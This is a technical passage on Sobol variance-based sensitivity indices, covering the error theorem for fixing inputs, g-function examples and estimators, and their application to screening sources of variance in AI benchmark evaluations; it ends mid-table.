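# Sobol Indices for Screening Uncertain Inputs, from Expensive Simulators to AI Evaluations

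## What Sobol indices measure, and what counts as an input to an AI evaluation

Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among the model's uncertain inputs. The two most important are the first-order index, which is the share of the variance that one input explains alone, averaged over all the others, and the total index, which also includes every effect the input has in combination with others. The indices are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol'. In *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, a tribute written after his death, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) write that the work was motivated by the question of how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes.

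Engineers and environmental scientists have long used Sobol indices on computer simulations. AI evaluation is a newer possible use. An evaluation gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. The score can also change with the wording of the prompt, the random seed or the grader. Evaluators want to know which of these factors to worry about, but every run costs money.

### Many inputs, costly runs

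An uncertain input, or factor, is anything that could reasonably have taken a different value and may change the output. In a simulator, it might be a material constant that engineers know only to within ten percent. In an evaluation, it might be the template that turns a question into a prompt. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty inputs with two values each give 1,048,576 combinations, and one run of a detailed simulator can take hours.

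*Sensitivity-driven adaptive construction of reduced-space surrogates* (2018) points out, though, that the output often responds to only a small subset of the inputs, so an analyst who can identify the rest saves a great deal of work. Part of the saving comes in building a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the slow model, because a surrogate with five inputs generally needs far fewer runs than one with fifty. Screening means sorting inputs into those that matter and those an analyst can ignore, without measuring each effect exactly.

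Screening requires an input distribution, which describes how uncertain the inputs are by assigning probabilities to their possible values. For example, a conductivity might be equally likely to lie anywhere between two bounds, or three prompt templates might each have probability one third. The stochastic dimension is the number of independent random variables needed to describe the uncertainty. If engineers know all but twelve of a simulator's two hundred parameters exactly, its stochastic dimension is at most twelve. Two inputs that always vary together count once. In *A Spline Dimensional Decomposition for Uncertainty Quantification in High Dimensions*, Rahman and Jahanbin (2021) treat anything above ten as high-dimensional, though they acknowledge that this threshold is subjective, and their largest example has a stochastic dimension of 34.

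The word "sensitivity" has a local and a global meaning. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, notes that most papers meant the local one, the partial derivative of the output with respect to one input at a chosen point. A global analysis considers the model over the full range of every input, so its results describe the model rather than one particular solution.

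In practice, the local approach means starting from a baseline and changing one input at a time. Saltelli (2016) reports that with ten inputs, this leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. This is because points that differ from the central baseline in a single input all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the box of possible combinations, and in ten dimensions that sphere fills only 0.25% of the box's volume. Local approaches still dominate in practically all disciplines, according to *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024).

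### The decomposition and the indices

Write the model as $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and suppose that the inputs are independent. Sobol' took each input to be uniform between 0 and 1, which loses nothing, because a change of scale can produce any other distribution from that one. The method splits $f$ into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots n}(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

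With $n$ inputs the sum has $2^n$ terms. One could split a function like this in endless ways, and a single condition picks out one of them. Every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own variables:

$$\int_0^1 f_{i_1 \dots i_s}(x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_s})\, dx_k = 0 \quad \text{for } k = i_1, \dots, i_s$$

Sobol' called the result the ANOVA-representation of $f$, after the analysis of variance in statistics. The condition determines each term in turn. The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. The term $f_i(x_i) = E[y \mid x_i] - f_0$ is the average output when input $i$ is fixed at a given value, minus the overall mean. For a pair, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = E[y \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$ is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects. This remainder is called an interaction, and interactions can also involve more than two inputs.

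The zero-mean condition also makes the variance add up. Take any two different terms. At least one variable appears in one of them and not in the other, and averaging over that variable first turns their product into zero. So if one squares both sides of the decomposition and takes the average, the cross products vanish and only the squares remain. Subtracting $f_0^2$ leaves the variance identity, in which $D$ is the variance of the output and each term on the right is the variance of one part:

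$$D = \sum_i D_i + \sum_{i<j} D_{ij} + \dots + D_{12\dots n}$$

Dividing every term by $D$ gives the Sobol indices, which are never negative and sum to 1. For input $i$ alone, this is the first-order index:

$$S_i = \frac{D_i}{D} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The total index adds all the interactions that the input takes part in, of whatever order. With $x_{\sim i}$ standing for every input except $i$, it is

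$$S_i^{T} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_{\sim i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) explains the numerator of the last form as the variance expected to remain after learning the values of all the other inputs. If almost none would remain, input $i$ hardly matters, alone or in combination with other inputs.

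Groups of inputs have indices too. Let $u$ be a group and $v$ all the inputs outside it. The group index $S_u$ is the sum of the shares of every term whose variables all belong to $u$, and the group's total index is $S_u^{T} = 1 - S_v$. With three inputs, $S_{(1,2)} = S_1 + S_2 + S_{12}$, while the total index of the same pair is $1 - S_3$, which also includes $S_{13}$, $S_{23}$ and $S_{123}$. An analyst can use group indices to test a dozen minor settings together before testing any of them separately. Kucherenko (2010) used the indices of subsets to find a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of leading inputs that account for nearly all the variance. The effective dimension can be much smaller than the stochastic dimension.

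First-order indices sum to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if $f$ is a plain sum of one-input functions. Total indices sum to at least 1, because each interaction counts once for every input involved. All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. When they are not, the variance no longer splits cleanly among them, and Francom and Nachtsheim point instead to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

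### Ranking, fixing and dropping terms

Sobol' listed three uses for the indices: ranking the inputs, fixing the unessential ones, and deleting high-order terms from the decomposition.

Ranking by first-order index works when those indices sum to nearly 1. Francom and Nachtsheim's running example, a ten-parameter model of the strength of materials, comes fairly close. One parameter explains about 70% of the variance on its own and two others explain about 10% and 5%, while the largest interaction accounts for 6%. Sobol' described a case where the ranking fails, in which two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements and the compounds containing both are important. Each element's first-order index may then be much smaller than the index of the pair, and both elements would rank near the bottom.

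Factor fixing, which means holding an input at one value because its effect is small enough, therefore calls for the total index. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) uses the now common method of keeping every input whose total index reaches a user-set threshold and holding the rest at their nominal values. *Bayesian calibration with summary statistics for the prediction of xenon diffusion* (2023), a study of nuclear fuel, likewise treats parameters with small total indices as known constants, which lowers the stochastic dimension. A theorem by Sobol' relates the error from fixing an input to that input's total index.

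The case for dropping the high-order terms is a hunch, which Sobol' credited to H. Rabitz, that low-order interactions have the main impact in many models. The hunch can fail. *Nondimensionalization, Variational Inequalities and Uncertainty Quantification in a Morphoelastic Model* (2026), a study of burn healing, examined whether the numerical solver succeeded or broke down. Three parameters had total indices of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.42, but their first-order indices were very low and no pairwise interaction was significant. This suggests that combinations of three or more parameters affected the outcome, and a shortened decomposition would discard those terms. A success-or-failure output probably makes this pattern more likely, since a breakdown may require several parameters to have awkward values at once. Benchmark questions scored pass or fail have the same kind of output.

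Much of this work predates the name "Sobol indices". Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio, written $\eta^2$, in 1905, and Ronald Fisher formalized the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Tarantola and colleagues trace the variance decomposition to Hoeffding in 1948 and to Efron and Stein in 1981. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the decomposition theorem and proposed a random-sampling algorithm for arbitrary groups of variables; an English version followed in 1993. In 2001, Sobol' regarded the indices as "more or less evident" and the algorithm as the breakthrough, because it needs only values of $f$. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, built on that work and proposed the total index, so analysts don't have to estimate every interaction separately. Many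 AI studies still report Pearson's ratio, which for a single input equals the first-order index, $\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_i])/\mathrm{Var}(y)$.

### An AI evaluation as a function

Let $y$ be the score that a model gets on a benchmark. Then

$$y = f(\text{items}, \text{template}, \text{examples}, \text{decoding}, \text{seed}, \text{judge}, \text{harness})$$

An item is one question or task in the benchmark. The template is the standard text around each item, and the examples are solved cases that the evaluator may show the model first (few-shot prompting, or zero-shot if there are none). Decoding covers the settings for picking each next piece of text, mainly the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The seed starts the random number generator used for that choice. A judge is a language model that scores another model's answers and has its own prompt and temperature. The harness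 is the software that formats prompts, runs the model and turns its answers into scores, including the rule for finding the final answer in a long response.

A configuration is one complete choice of values for all the settable inputs. Most of these inputs are categorical, but Sobol indices still apply, since one can average over three templates as easily as over a range of temperatures. The stochastic dimension is the number of inputs, so a template with thirty versions adds only one dimension. Evaluators usually leave the model under test off the list of inputs because its performance is what they are trying to measure. When they compare several models, they can include the model as another input, and a large share of the variance is then desirable because it means the scores depend largely on which model is tested.

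The evaluator chooses some of these inputs, such as the judge, the harness and the temperature, while others, such as the particular answer that random sampling produces, are left to chance. Items can be either fixed or random, depending on which kind of accuracy is being measured. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, developed a statistical model of benchmark results for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The items are constants for benchmark accuracy but a sample for generalized accuracy, so the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and a difference between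 two models that is significant for benchmark accuracy may not be significant for generalized accuracy.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) classifies inputs by how an evaluator can reduce their influence. It treats items, prompt variants and repeated runs as random, and averaging over more of them reduces their contribution. It treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed choices, whose effect can't be reduced by repetition within one design, so the evaluator has to try other designs. Although people write the prompts, the paper treats their wording as random because it assumes that all the variants measure the same thing, which requires them to share the task, the answer format and the scoring mode.

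Sobol indices require a probability distribution for both kinds of input. For an input that someone chooses, the distribution can only describe what a reasonable evaluator might have chosen, which is a judgment that people can dispute.

Another difficulty is that some simulators return different outputs for the same inputs. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) writes such a simulator as $f(X, \omega)$, where $X$ is the uncertain parameters and $\omega$ is the simulator's own randomness. An analyst can average over $\omega$ first and compute the indices of the averaged output, or compute the indices for each value of $\omega$, in which case the indices are themselves random variables. A language model that samples its answers is a simulator of this type. Averaging first removes run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration,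 so an evaluator who reports single runs has to account for it separately.

Studies of language models have begun to measure noise and prompt effects side by side. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimated seed noise from ten seeds on one standard prompt, and prompt sensitivity from thirty prompt variants at temperature 0. This design separates the two sources, but it measures each at only one setting of the other, so it cannot show whether some wordings make a model more erratic than others. Neither estimate can serve as the numerator of a Sobol index, because that requires averaging over all the other inputs.

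### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose an evaluator could use either of two templates, with or without examples, and all four configurations are equally likely. The scores below are invented and include no run-to-run noise.

| | With examples | Without examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First template | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| Second template | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| Average | 62 | 58 | 60 |

The mean is 60. The four scores differ from it by 10, −2, −6 and −2, so the variance, the average of the squared differences, is 144/4 = 36.

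The template averages, 64 and 56, are each 4 points from the mean, so the template alone contributes a variance of 16. The few-shot averages, 62 and 58, are each 2 points from the mean, which contributes 4. Adding these effects to the mean predicts scores of 66 and 62 for the first template and 58 and 54 for the second. Each prediction is 4 points above or below the actual score, so the interaction contributes 16. The three contributions sum to 16 + 4 + 16 = 36, as the variance identity requires.

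| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 16/36 = 0.44 | 32/36 = 0.89 |
| Few-shot setting | 4/36 = 0.11 | 20/36 = 0.56 |

We can check the 0.56 by fixing the template and varying only the few-shot setting. The variance is 36 under the first template (70 against 58) and 4 under the second (54 against 58). The average is 20, and dividing it by the total variance, which is also 36, gives 0.56.

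The first-order index for examples is only 0.11 because it is based on their average effect across the two templates, a gain of 4 points. Examples raise the first template's score by 12 points and lower the second's by 4, so the effects partly cancel. An evaluator who looked only at this index would fix the input, probably at no examples, since shorter prompts cost less. Both templates would then score 58, and the evaluator would miss the 16-point difference between them when examples are shown.

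Changing one input at a time does no better. If the baseline is the second template without examples, switching the template leaves the score at 58 and adding examples lowers it to 54. The evaluator would conclude that the template doesn't matter and that examples lower the score, and would never test the configuration that scores 70.

The indices also depend on the input distribution. If only one evaluation in ten used examples, the variance would fall to 7.84. The first-order and total indices would become 0.08 and 0.82 for the template, and 0.18 and 0.92 for the few-shot setting. This reverses the ranking of the two inputs, although no score has changed. Run-to-run noise also affects the indices. Noise with a variance of 12 in every configuration would raise the original variance from 36 to 48 and cut the template's first-order index from 0.44 to 0.33.

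Real evaluations show the same gap between the two indices. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) analyzed the scores that several judges gave under several prompting strategies. The judge's identity accounts for 0.087 of the variance (measured by $\eta^2$), the strategy for 0.012, and their interaction for 0.056. If judges and strategies carry equal weight, the strategy has a first-order index of 0.012 and a total index of at least 0.068 (0.012 + 0.056), more than five times as large. Any interaction between strategy and a further input, such as the language of the text, would increase the total index. On mathematics tasks, the interaction accounted for 0.297 of the variance, more than the 0.222 for the judge's identity.

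Real evaluations also show effects that change direction, as the few-shot effect does in the invented example. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade how AI agents call software tools, replaced a structured scoring rubric with a one-sentence instruction. Agreement with the correct verdicts fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for the judge Qwen3-32B, while varying the temperature changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. This result did not generalize to a second pairing of judge and graded model, where the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

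## When an input can be fixed: the error theorem and a test function

An analyst who fixes an input at one value simplifies the model but introduces an error, often of unknown size. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007) proved in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis* that if the analyst picks the value at random, the expected error is exactly twice the total index of the fixed input or group of inputs.

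### The theorem and its proof

Let $z$ be the group of inputs to fix and $y$ all the others. Fixing $z$ at a value $z_0$ means using $f(y, z_0)$ in place of $f(y, z)$. The error is the average squared difference between the two, divided by the output variance $D$:

$$\delta(z_0) = \frac{1}{D}\, E\left[\big(f(y,z) - f(y,z_0)\big)^2\right]$$

Always predicting the mean output gives an error of exactly 1 on this scale, and Sobol′ pointed out that no other constant does better. A good approximation therefore has an error far below 1.

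By the theorem, the error is at least the total index of the group, $\delta(z_0) \ge S_z^{T}$, for every choice of $z_0$. If $z_0$ is drawn at random from the input distribution, the expected error is twice that index, $E[\delta(z_0)] = 2 S_z^{T}$.

To prove it, collect the terms of the variance decomposition into four parts:

$$f(y,z) = f_0 + g_1(y) + g_2(z) + g_{12}(y,z)$$

Here $g_1$ contains every term that depends only on $y$, $g_2$ every term that depends only on $z$, and $g_{12}$ the interactions between the two groups. If $g_2$ and $g_{12}$ have variances $D_z$ and $D_{yz}$, the total index of the group is $S_z^{T} = (D_z + D_{yz})/D$. Subtracting $f(y, z_0)$ from $f(y,z)$ cancels $f_0$ and $g_1$:

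$$f(y,z) - f(y,z_0) = g_2(z) + g_{12}(y,z) - g_2(z_0) - g_{12}(y,z_0)$$

Now square this and average over $y$ and $z$. The zero-mean condition again removes the cross products, so only the squares remain:

$$\delta(z_0) = S_z^{T} + \frac{1}{D}\left[g_2(z_0)^2 + E_y\, g_{12}(y,z_0)^2\right]$$

The bracket cannot be negative, which proves the lower bound. Its average over random $z_0$ is $D_z + D_{yz}$, so the average error is twice the total index, which proves the rest.

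The factor of two arises because, for any given $y$, the true output and the approximation are two independent draws of the same quantity, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, showed that the lower bound, the total index, is the error of the best possible approximation that does not use $z$. That approximation is the average of the output over $z$, so averaging over an input gives half the expected error of fixing it at random.

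An analyst who fixes an input does so once, and may be unlucky. The ratio $\delta(z_0)/S_z^{T} - 1$ is never negative and has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Hence, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left\{\delta(z_0) < \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) S_z^{T}\right\} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the error is below three times the total index at least half the time. For 90% confidence, the multiple rises to eleven. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model.

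Sobol' and his co-authors worked with uniform inputs. Alexanderian's *On spectral methods for variance based sensitivity analysis* (2013) re-proved both results for normal, gamma and beta inputs when polynomials represent the output. The proof above uses only averages and independence, so it also covers categorical inputs such as prompt templates.

In the two-by-two evaluation example, the few-shot setting has a total index of 0.56, so fixing it gives an error of 1.11, which is worse than always predicting the mean score of 60. The error is the same whichever setting is chosen, because there are only two and they are equally likely. Running each template with and without examples and averaging the two scores would reduce the error to 0.56. Fixing any input at random is worse than predicting the mean whenever the input's total index exceeds 0.5.

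### The eight-input g-function

To illustrate the theorem, Sobol' and colleagues used the g-function, a standard test case because its indices have exact formulas. It is a product with one factor for each input, and every input is uniform between 0 and 1:

$$f = \prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x_i), \qquad g_i(x_i) = \frac{|4x_i - 2| + a_i}{1 + a_i}$$

Each factor averages 1, and the constant $a_i$ controls how far it varies from that average. With $a_i = 0$ the factor ranges from 0 to 2, and with $a_i = 99$ only from 0.99 to 1.01. The variance due to one input alone is $D_i = 1/[3(1+a_i)^2]$, and the variance due to an interaction is the product of the $D_i$ of the interacting inputs. The total variance is $D = \prod_i (1 + D_i) - 1$, or 0.465 for the eight constants below.

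| Input | $a_i$ | First-order index | Total index | Average error if fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.716 | 0.787 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.242 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 5 to 8 (each) | 99 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Fixing input 4 produces an average error of about 2% of the output variance. Sobol' and colleagues checked this by computing the error at 100 evenly spaced values of the input, and the average agreed with the theorem. They then treated inputs 4 to 8 as one group. The group's total index is 0.011, so fixing all five inputs produces an average error of 2.2%, only 0.2 percentage points more than fixing input 4 alone, and leaves three uncertain inputs in the model.

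The error at a particular value can be quite different from the average. For a single input of the g-function, the error formula reduces to

$$\delta(z_0) = S_i^{T}\left[1 + 3\left(|4z_0 - 2| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The error is smallest when the input is fixed at 0.25 or 0.75, where the factor $g_i$ equals its mean and the error equals the total index. It is largest at 0, 0.5 and 1, where it is four times the total index. For input 4, the error therefore ranges from about 1% to 4% of the variance. Analysts often fix an input at the mean of its distribution, but here the mean is 0.5, one of the three worst choices.

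### Effective dimension

The g-function has eight inputs but behaves like a function of far fewer. Effective dimension measures this, and *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) defines it in two ways. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest $r$ for which the first $r$ inputs, with all the interactions among them, account for at least 99% of the variance. In the superposition sense, it is the smallest $r$ for which the terms involving at most $r$ inputs at a time together account for at least 99%, however many inputs appear across those terms.

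For the eight-input g-function, inputs 1 to 3 account for 98.9% of the variance, just below the 99% threshold, so the truncation dimension is 4. Single-input terms account for 92.6%, and adding the pairs brings the share to 99.9%, so the superposition dimension is 2. Factor fixing needs a low truncation dimension. If the first $r$ inputs account for 99% of the variance, the rest have a group total index of at most 0.01, and fixing all of them produces an average error of at most 2% of the variance. A low superposition dimension instead justifies dropping the high-order terms, since by another of Sobol′'s theorems the resulting error equals the sum of the dropped indices.

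In the early 1990s, specialists in quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads sample points more evenly than random draws, limited one implementation to 12 inputs. In 1995, Paskov and Traub reported that such methods worked very well on financial valuation problems with 360 inputs. Their functions were proprietary, but Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen studied similar ones and found them nearly additive, meaning close to a sum of one-input functions. In one, the 360 first-order indices added up to about 0.9996, so its superposition dimension is 1. Its truncation dimension may still be large, because all 360 inputs could matter a little. A function they included as a harder test was only about 94% additive, so its superposition dimension is at least 2.

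Effective dimension is hard to estimate, and Owen describes an easier alternative, the mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs per term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. An interaction among three inputs appears in three total indices, so the mean dimension is the sum of all the total indices. For the eight-input g-function it is 1.07. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) applied the measure to a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels. In the network's next-to-last layer, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 2.0, so the network mostly used pixels one, two or three at a time. When the mean dimension is 2, interactions among 100 or more inputs account for at most about 1% of the variance.

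Many functions are like this partly because inputs with small effects have even smaller interactions. In the g-function, two inputs that each contribute a variance of 0.01 have an interaction with a variance of 0.0001. Smoothness also helps. According to *Fast Hyperbolic Wavelet Regression meets ANOVA* (2021), functions with enough smooth mixed derivatives provably have low effective dimension in the superposition sense, and so do many real-world problems. But evaluators can't rely on that argument for categorical inputs such as judges or templates, where smoothness means little.

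Simulators are not guaranteed to have low effective dimension either. If all eight constants in the g-function are 0, each input has a total index of 0.278, and the first-order indices together explain only 30% of the variance. Reaching 99% requires interactions of up to five inputs, and no input can safely be fixed. The formula looks as simple as before, which supports Owen's remark that one cannot necessarily tell from a formula whether low-order terms dominate.

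### Thresholds for small indices

Analysts disagree about how small a total index must be before they fix the input. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach* (Wang, Guillaume and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 among published cutoffs. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which it describes as running from conservative to liberal. The theorem converts each cutoff into an error, shown in the last column below as the square root of the average squared error, in standard deviations of the output.

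| Total index of the fixed input | Average squared error, as a share of the variance | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Cutoffs for the total index look stricter than they are because the index is a share of variance, which is measured in squared units. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across configurations, fixing an input with a total index of 0.01 produces a typical error of about 0.85 points. With an index of 0.10, the error is 2.7 points, which could easily exceed the gap between two competing models.

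A cutoff also has to be applied to estimated indices, and small indices are hard to estimate accurately. On its own, input 5 of the g-function contributes a variance of about 0.000033. Sobol's original algorithm computes this by subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, from an average close to 1.000033, so even a tiny sampling error in either can be larger than the result. Sobol' and colleagues reduced this problem by doing the subtraction for each run before averaging.

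Inputs near the cutoff are easy to misclassify even with a good method. Lo Piano and colleagues estimated the indices of the same eight-input function from 512 runs, using a polynomial surrogate. The estimates typically classified every input correctly at a cutoff of 0.05, but at 0.01 they typically missed one of the four inputs above the cutoff, presumably input 4, whose true index is 0.0105.

Instead of using a fixed cutoff, an analyst can add a dummy input, a variable that the model never uses. Its true index is zero, so any other estimate is sampling error. As Wang and colleagues describe the test, an input counts as insensitive if the confidence interval of its index overlaps with that of the dummy. The cutoff then adapts to the number of runs, but this can mislead in a small study, where the intervals are wide and many inputs will overlap with the dummy. In an AI evaluation, the dummy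 could be an arbitrary label attached to each run. If the evaluator changes only the label and runs the model again, any change in the score is run-to-run noise, so the dummy's total index would estimate the share of the variance due to noise.

### When the error is larger than expected

Wang and colleagues tested how well such rules protect the model's actual predictions. They used a g-function with 21 inputs, of which four have a strong influence, seven moderate, four weak, and six almost none. The constants for these last six are between 70 and 99. They fixed inputs at 0.25, where an input's factor in the g-function equals 1 and so doesn't change the product. Their main error measure was the relative mean absolute error, which is the average absolute change in the output divided by the average output. They initially tolerated an error of 5%.

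Their procedure starts by ranking the inputs and grouping those whose ranks the available runs cannot separate. It then fixes the groups one after another, from the least influential upward, and measures the error directly by running the model with and without the inputs fixed. This required only three error evaluations, compared with about two million possible combinations of fixed inputs. With the six least influential inputs fixed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error was 1.83%. With nine fixed, the interval was roughly 4.5% to 6%, and the researchers raised their tolerance to 6% instead of doing more runs. Under the common cutoff of 0.01, they would have fixed ten inputs, for an error of 7.7%.

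This result does not contradict the theorem. With the default of 0.25, the scaled squared error exactly equals the group total index of the ten inputs, which is only 0.012. But the standard deviation of this output is about 1.7 times its mean, so even an error that is a small share of the variance is noticeable relative to the mean. The correlation between the original and simplified outputs was a more lenient measure. It suggested that twelve inputs could be fixed, but the mean absolute error was then nearly 20%. Correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a change of scale, so it can stay high even when every prediction is wrong.

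The default value matters even more when an analyst fixes several inputs at once. Moving the default from 0.25 to 0 or 0.5 raised the error from fixing the six least influential inputs to as much as 7.4%. At 0, each of these inputs' factors is at its maximum, between 1% and 1.4% above its mean, and multiplying the factors together raises every prediction by 7.4%. The scaled squared error is then about 20 times the group's total index, although for a single input it can never exceed four times that input's total index. Randomly drawn defaults would rarely all be this extreme, but they will be if an engineer sets every minor parameter to its minimum.

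Wang and colleagues describe three common ways to choose the default: the model's nominal value, the mean of the distribution, or a random value. They add that a cautious analyst could test the value that causes the largest error. Hart and Gremaud explain that the error has no tight upper limit without further assumptions, because the function may vary most at values that are improbable under the input distribution, and the default may be one of those values. In the two-by-two example, if only one evaluation in ten uses examples, fixing the setting at "no examples" gives an error of 1.02, while fixing it at "with examples" gives 9.2.

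Even with sensible defaults, the errors from fixing individually harmless inputs can add up. The total index of a group of independent inputs is at most the sum of their individual total indices. Ten inputs with a total index of 0.009 each would all fall below a cutoff of 0.01, but the group's total index could be as high as 0.09, which would mean an average error of 18% of the variance. An analyst should therefore apply the cutoff to the group's total index.

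When inputs are dependent, the total index of a pair can exceed the sum of the two inputs' total indices. Hart and Gremaud give an example in which two inputs have small total indices but the pair has a large one, because each input can substitute for the other. Something similar could happen if most laboratories paired each AI judge with its own judging prompt. The prompt would then nearly identify the judge, so either input would seem unnecessary as long as the other remained.

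All these errors are averages over the whole input distribution, so they can miss changes in the extremes, which some users care about most. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with $f = (0.5x_1 + x_2)^2$, where both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 0.5 barely changes the mean, but it narrows the output range from between 0 and 2.25 to between about 0.06 and 1.56. For questions about rare events or skewed outputs, they recommend measuring the error in the quantity of interest itself, such as the probability of failure or the average output in the worst few percent of cases. Similarly, a small total index for the prompt doesn't justify testing only one prompt if an evaluator wants to know how badly a model behaves under its worst one.

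## What it costs to estimate the indices, and cheaper ways to screen

Before applying a cutoff to a total index, an analyst has to estimate the index by running the model. The obvious way to estimate a first-order index is with a double loop, which fixes the input at one value, averages the output over 1,000 random draws of the other inputs, and repeats this for 1,000 values of the input. This takes a million runs for one index and twelve million for twelve inputs. *Implementation Algorithm*, a short guide to the calculation, says this is too many runs to be practical and describes a sampling scheme that needs only a few thousand per input.

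### The matrices A and B

The scheme has four steps, for a model with $d$ independent inputs:

1. Draw a matrix $A$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is one configuration, drawn at random from the input distribution, and each column holds the values of one input.
2. Draw a second matrix $B$ of the same size, independently of the first.
3. For each input $i$, copy $A$ and replace column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. This gives $d$ hybrid matrices, written $A_B^{(i)}$.
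4. Run the model on every row of $A$, $B$ and the hybrids.

There are $d + 2$ matrices with $N$ rows each, so the total is $N(d+2)$ runs.

A row of the hybrid matrix $A_B^{(i)}$ differs from the same row of $A$ only in input $i$, and has only input $i$ in common with the same row of $B$. Comparing it with $B$ gives the first-order index, and comparing it with $A$ gives the total index. With $V$ for the output variance, estimated from the same runs, the two estimators are

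$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{NV}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(B)_j\left[f(A_B^{(i)})_j - f(A)_j\right]$$

$$S_i^{T} \approx \frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_j - f(A_B^{(i)})_j\right]^2$$

In the first formula, the rows of $B$ and the hybrid share only input $i$, so the product of their outputs averages $f_0^2 + D_i$. The rows of $B$ and $A$ share no inputs, so the product of their outputs averages $f_0^2$. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves $D_i$, the variance due to input $i$ alone.

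The second formula is known as Jansen's estimator, after a 1999 paper. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1982 Russian publication by Šaltenis and co-workers. By the theorem on fixing inputs, the mean squared change divided by the output variance is twice the total index, so half of that ratio gives the index.

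In the two-by-two evaluation example, suppose a row of $A$ is the first template with examples, which scores 70, and the same row of $B$ is the second template without examples. The hybrid for the template is then the second template with examples, which scores 54. Half the squared difference between these scores is 128. A row gives 0 if $A$ and $B$ have the same template there or if the configuration in $A$ has no examples. Over many rows the average is 32, and dividing by the variance of 36 gives a total index of 0.89.

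An analyst who needs only total indices can skip the runs on $B$, which reduces the number of runs to $N(d+1)$. Saltelli and colleagues also tried to get more comparisons per run by adding more matrices and mixing all of them. With six inputs and about 500 runs, these designs gave up to seven times as many comparisons, but they used fewer original rows and the estimates became less accurate.

The choice of formula matters more. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight estimators of the total index on thousands of randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs was about 0.9 for Jansen's estimator and about 0.35 for Homma and Saltelli's original formula. The comparison may slightly favor Jansen's estimator, because the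 researchers also used it, with a large sample, to compute the "true" indices. But two other formulas did about equally well on both ranking and accuracy, so this choice doesn't explain the older formula's poor results.

### A test with fifteen inputs

Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, built a system of AI agents that selects and runs sensitivity analyses. One of their tests was a g-function with fifteen inputs, where the task was to find which inputs could be fixed. The exact indices follow from the formulas for the g-function:

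| Input | $a_i$ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.289 |
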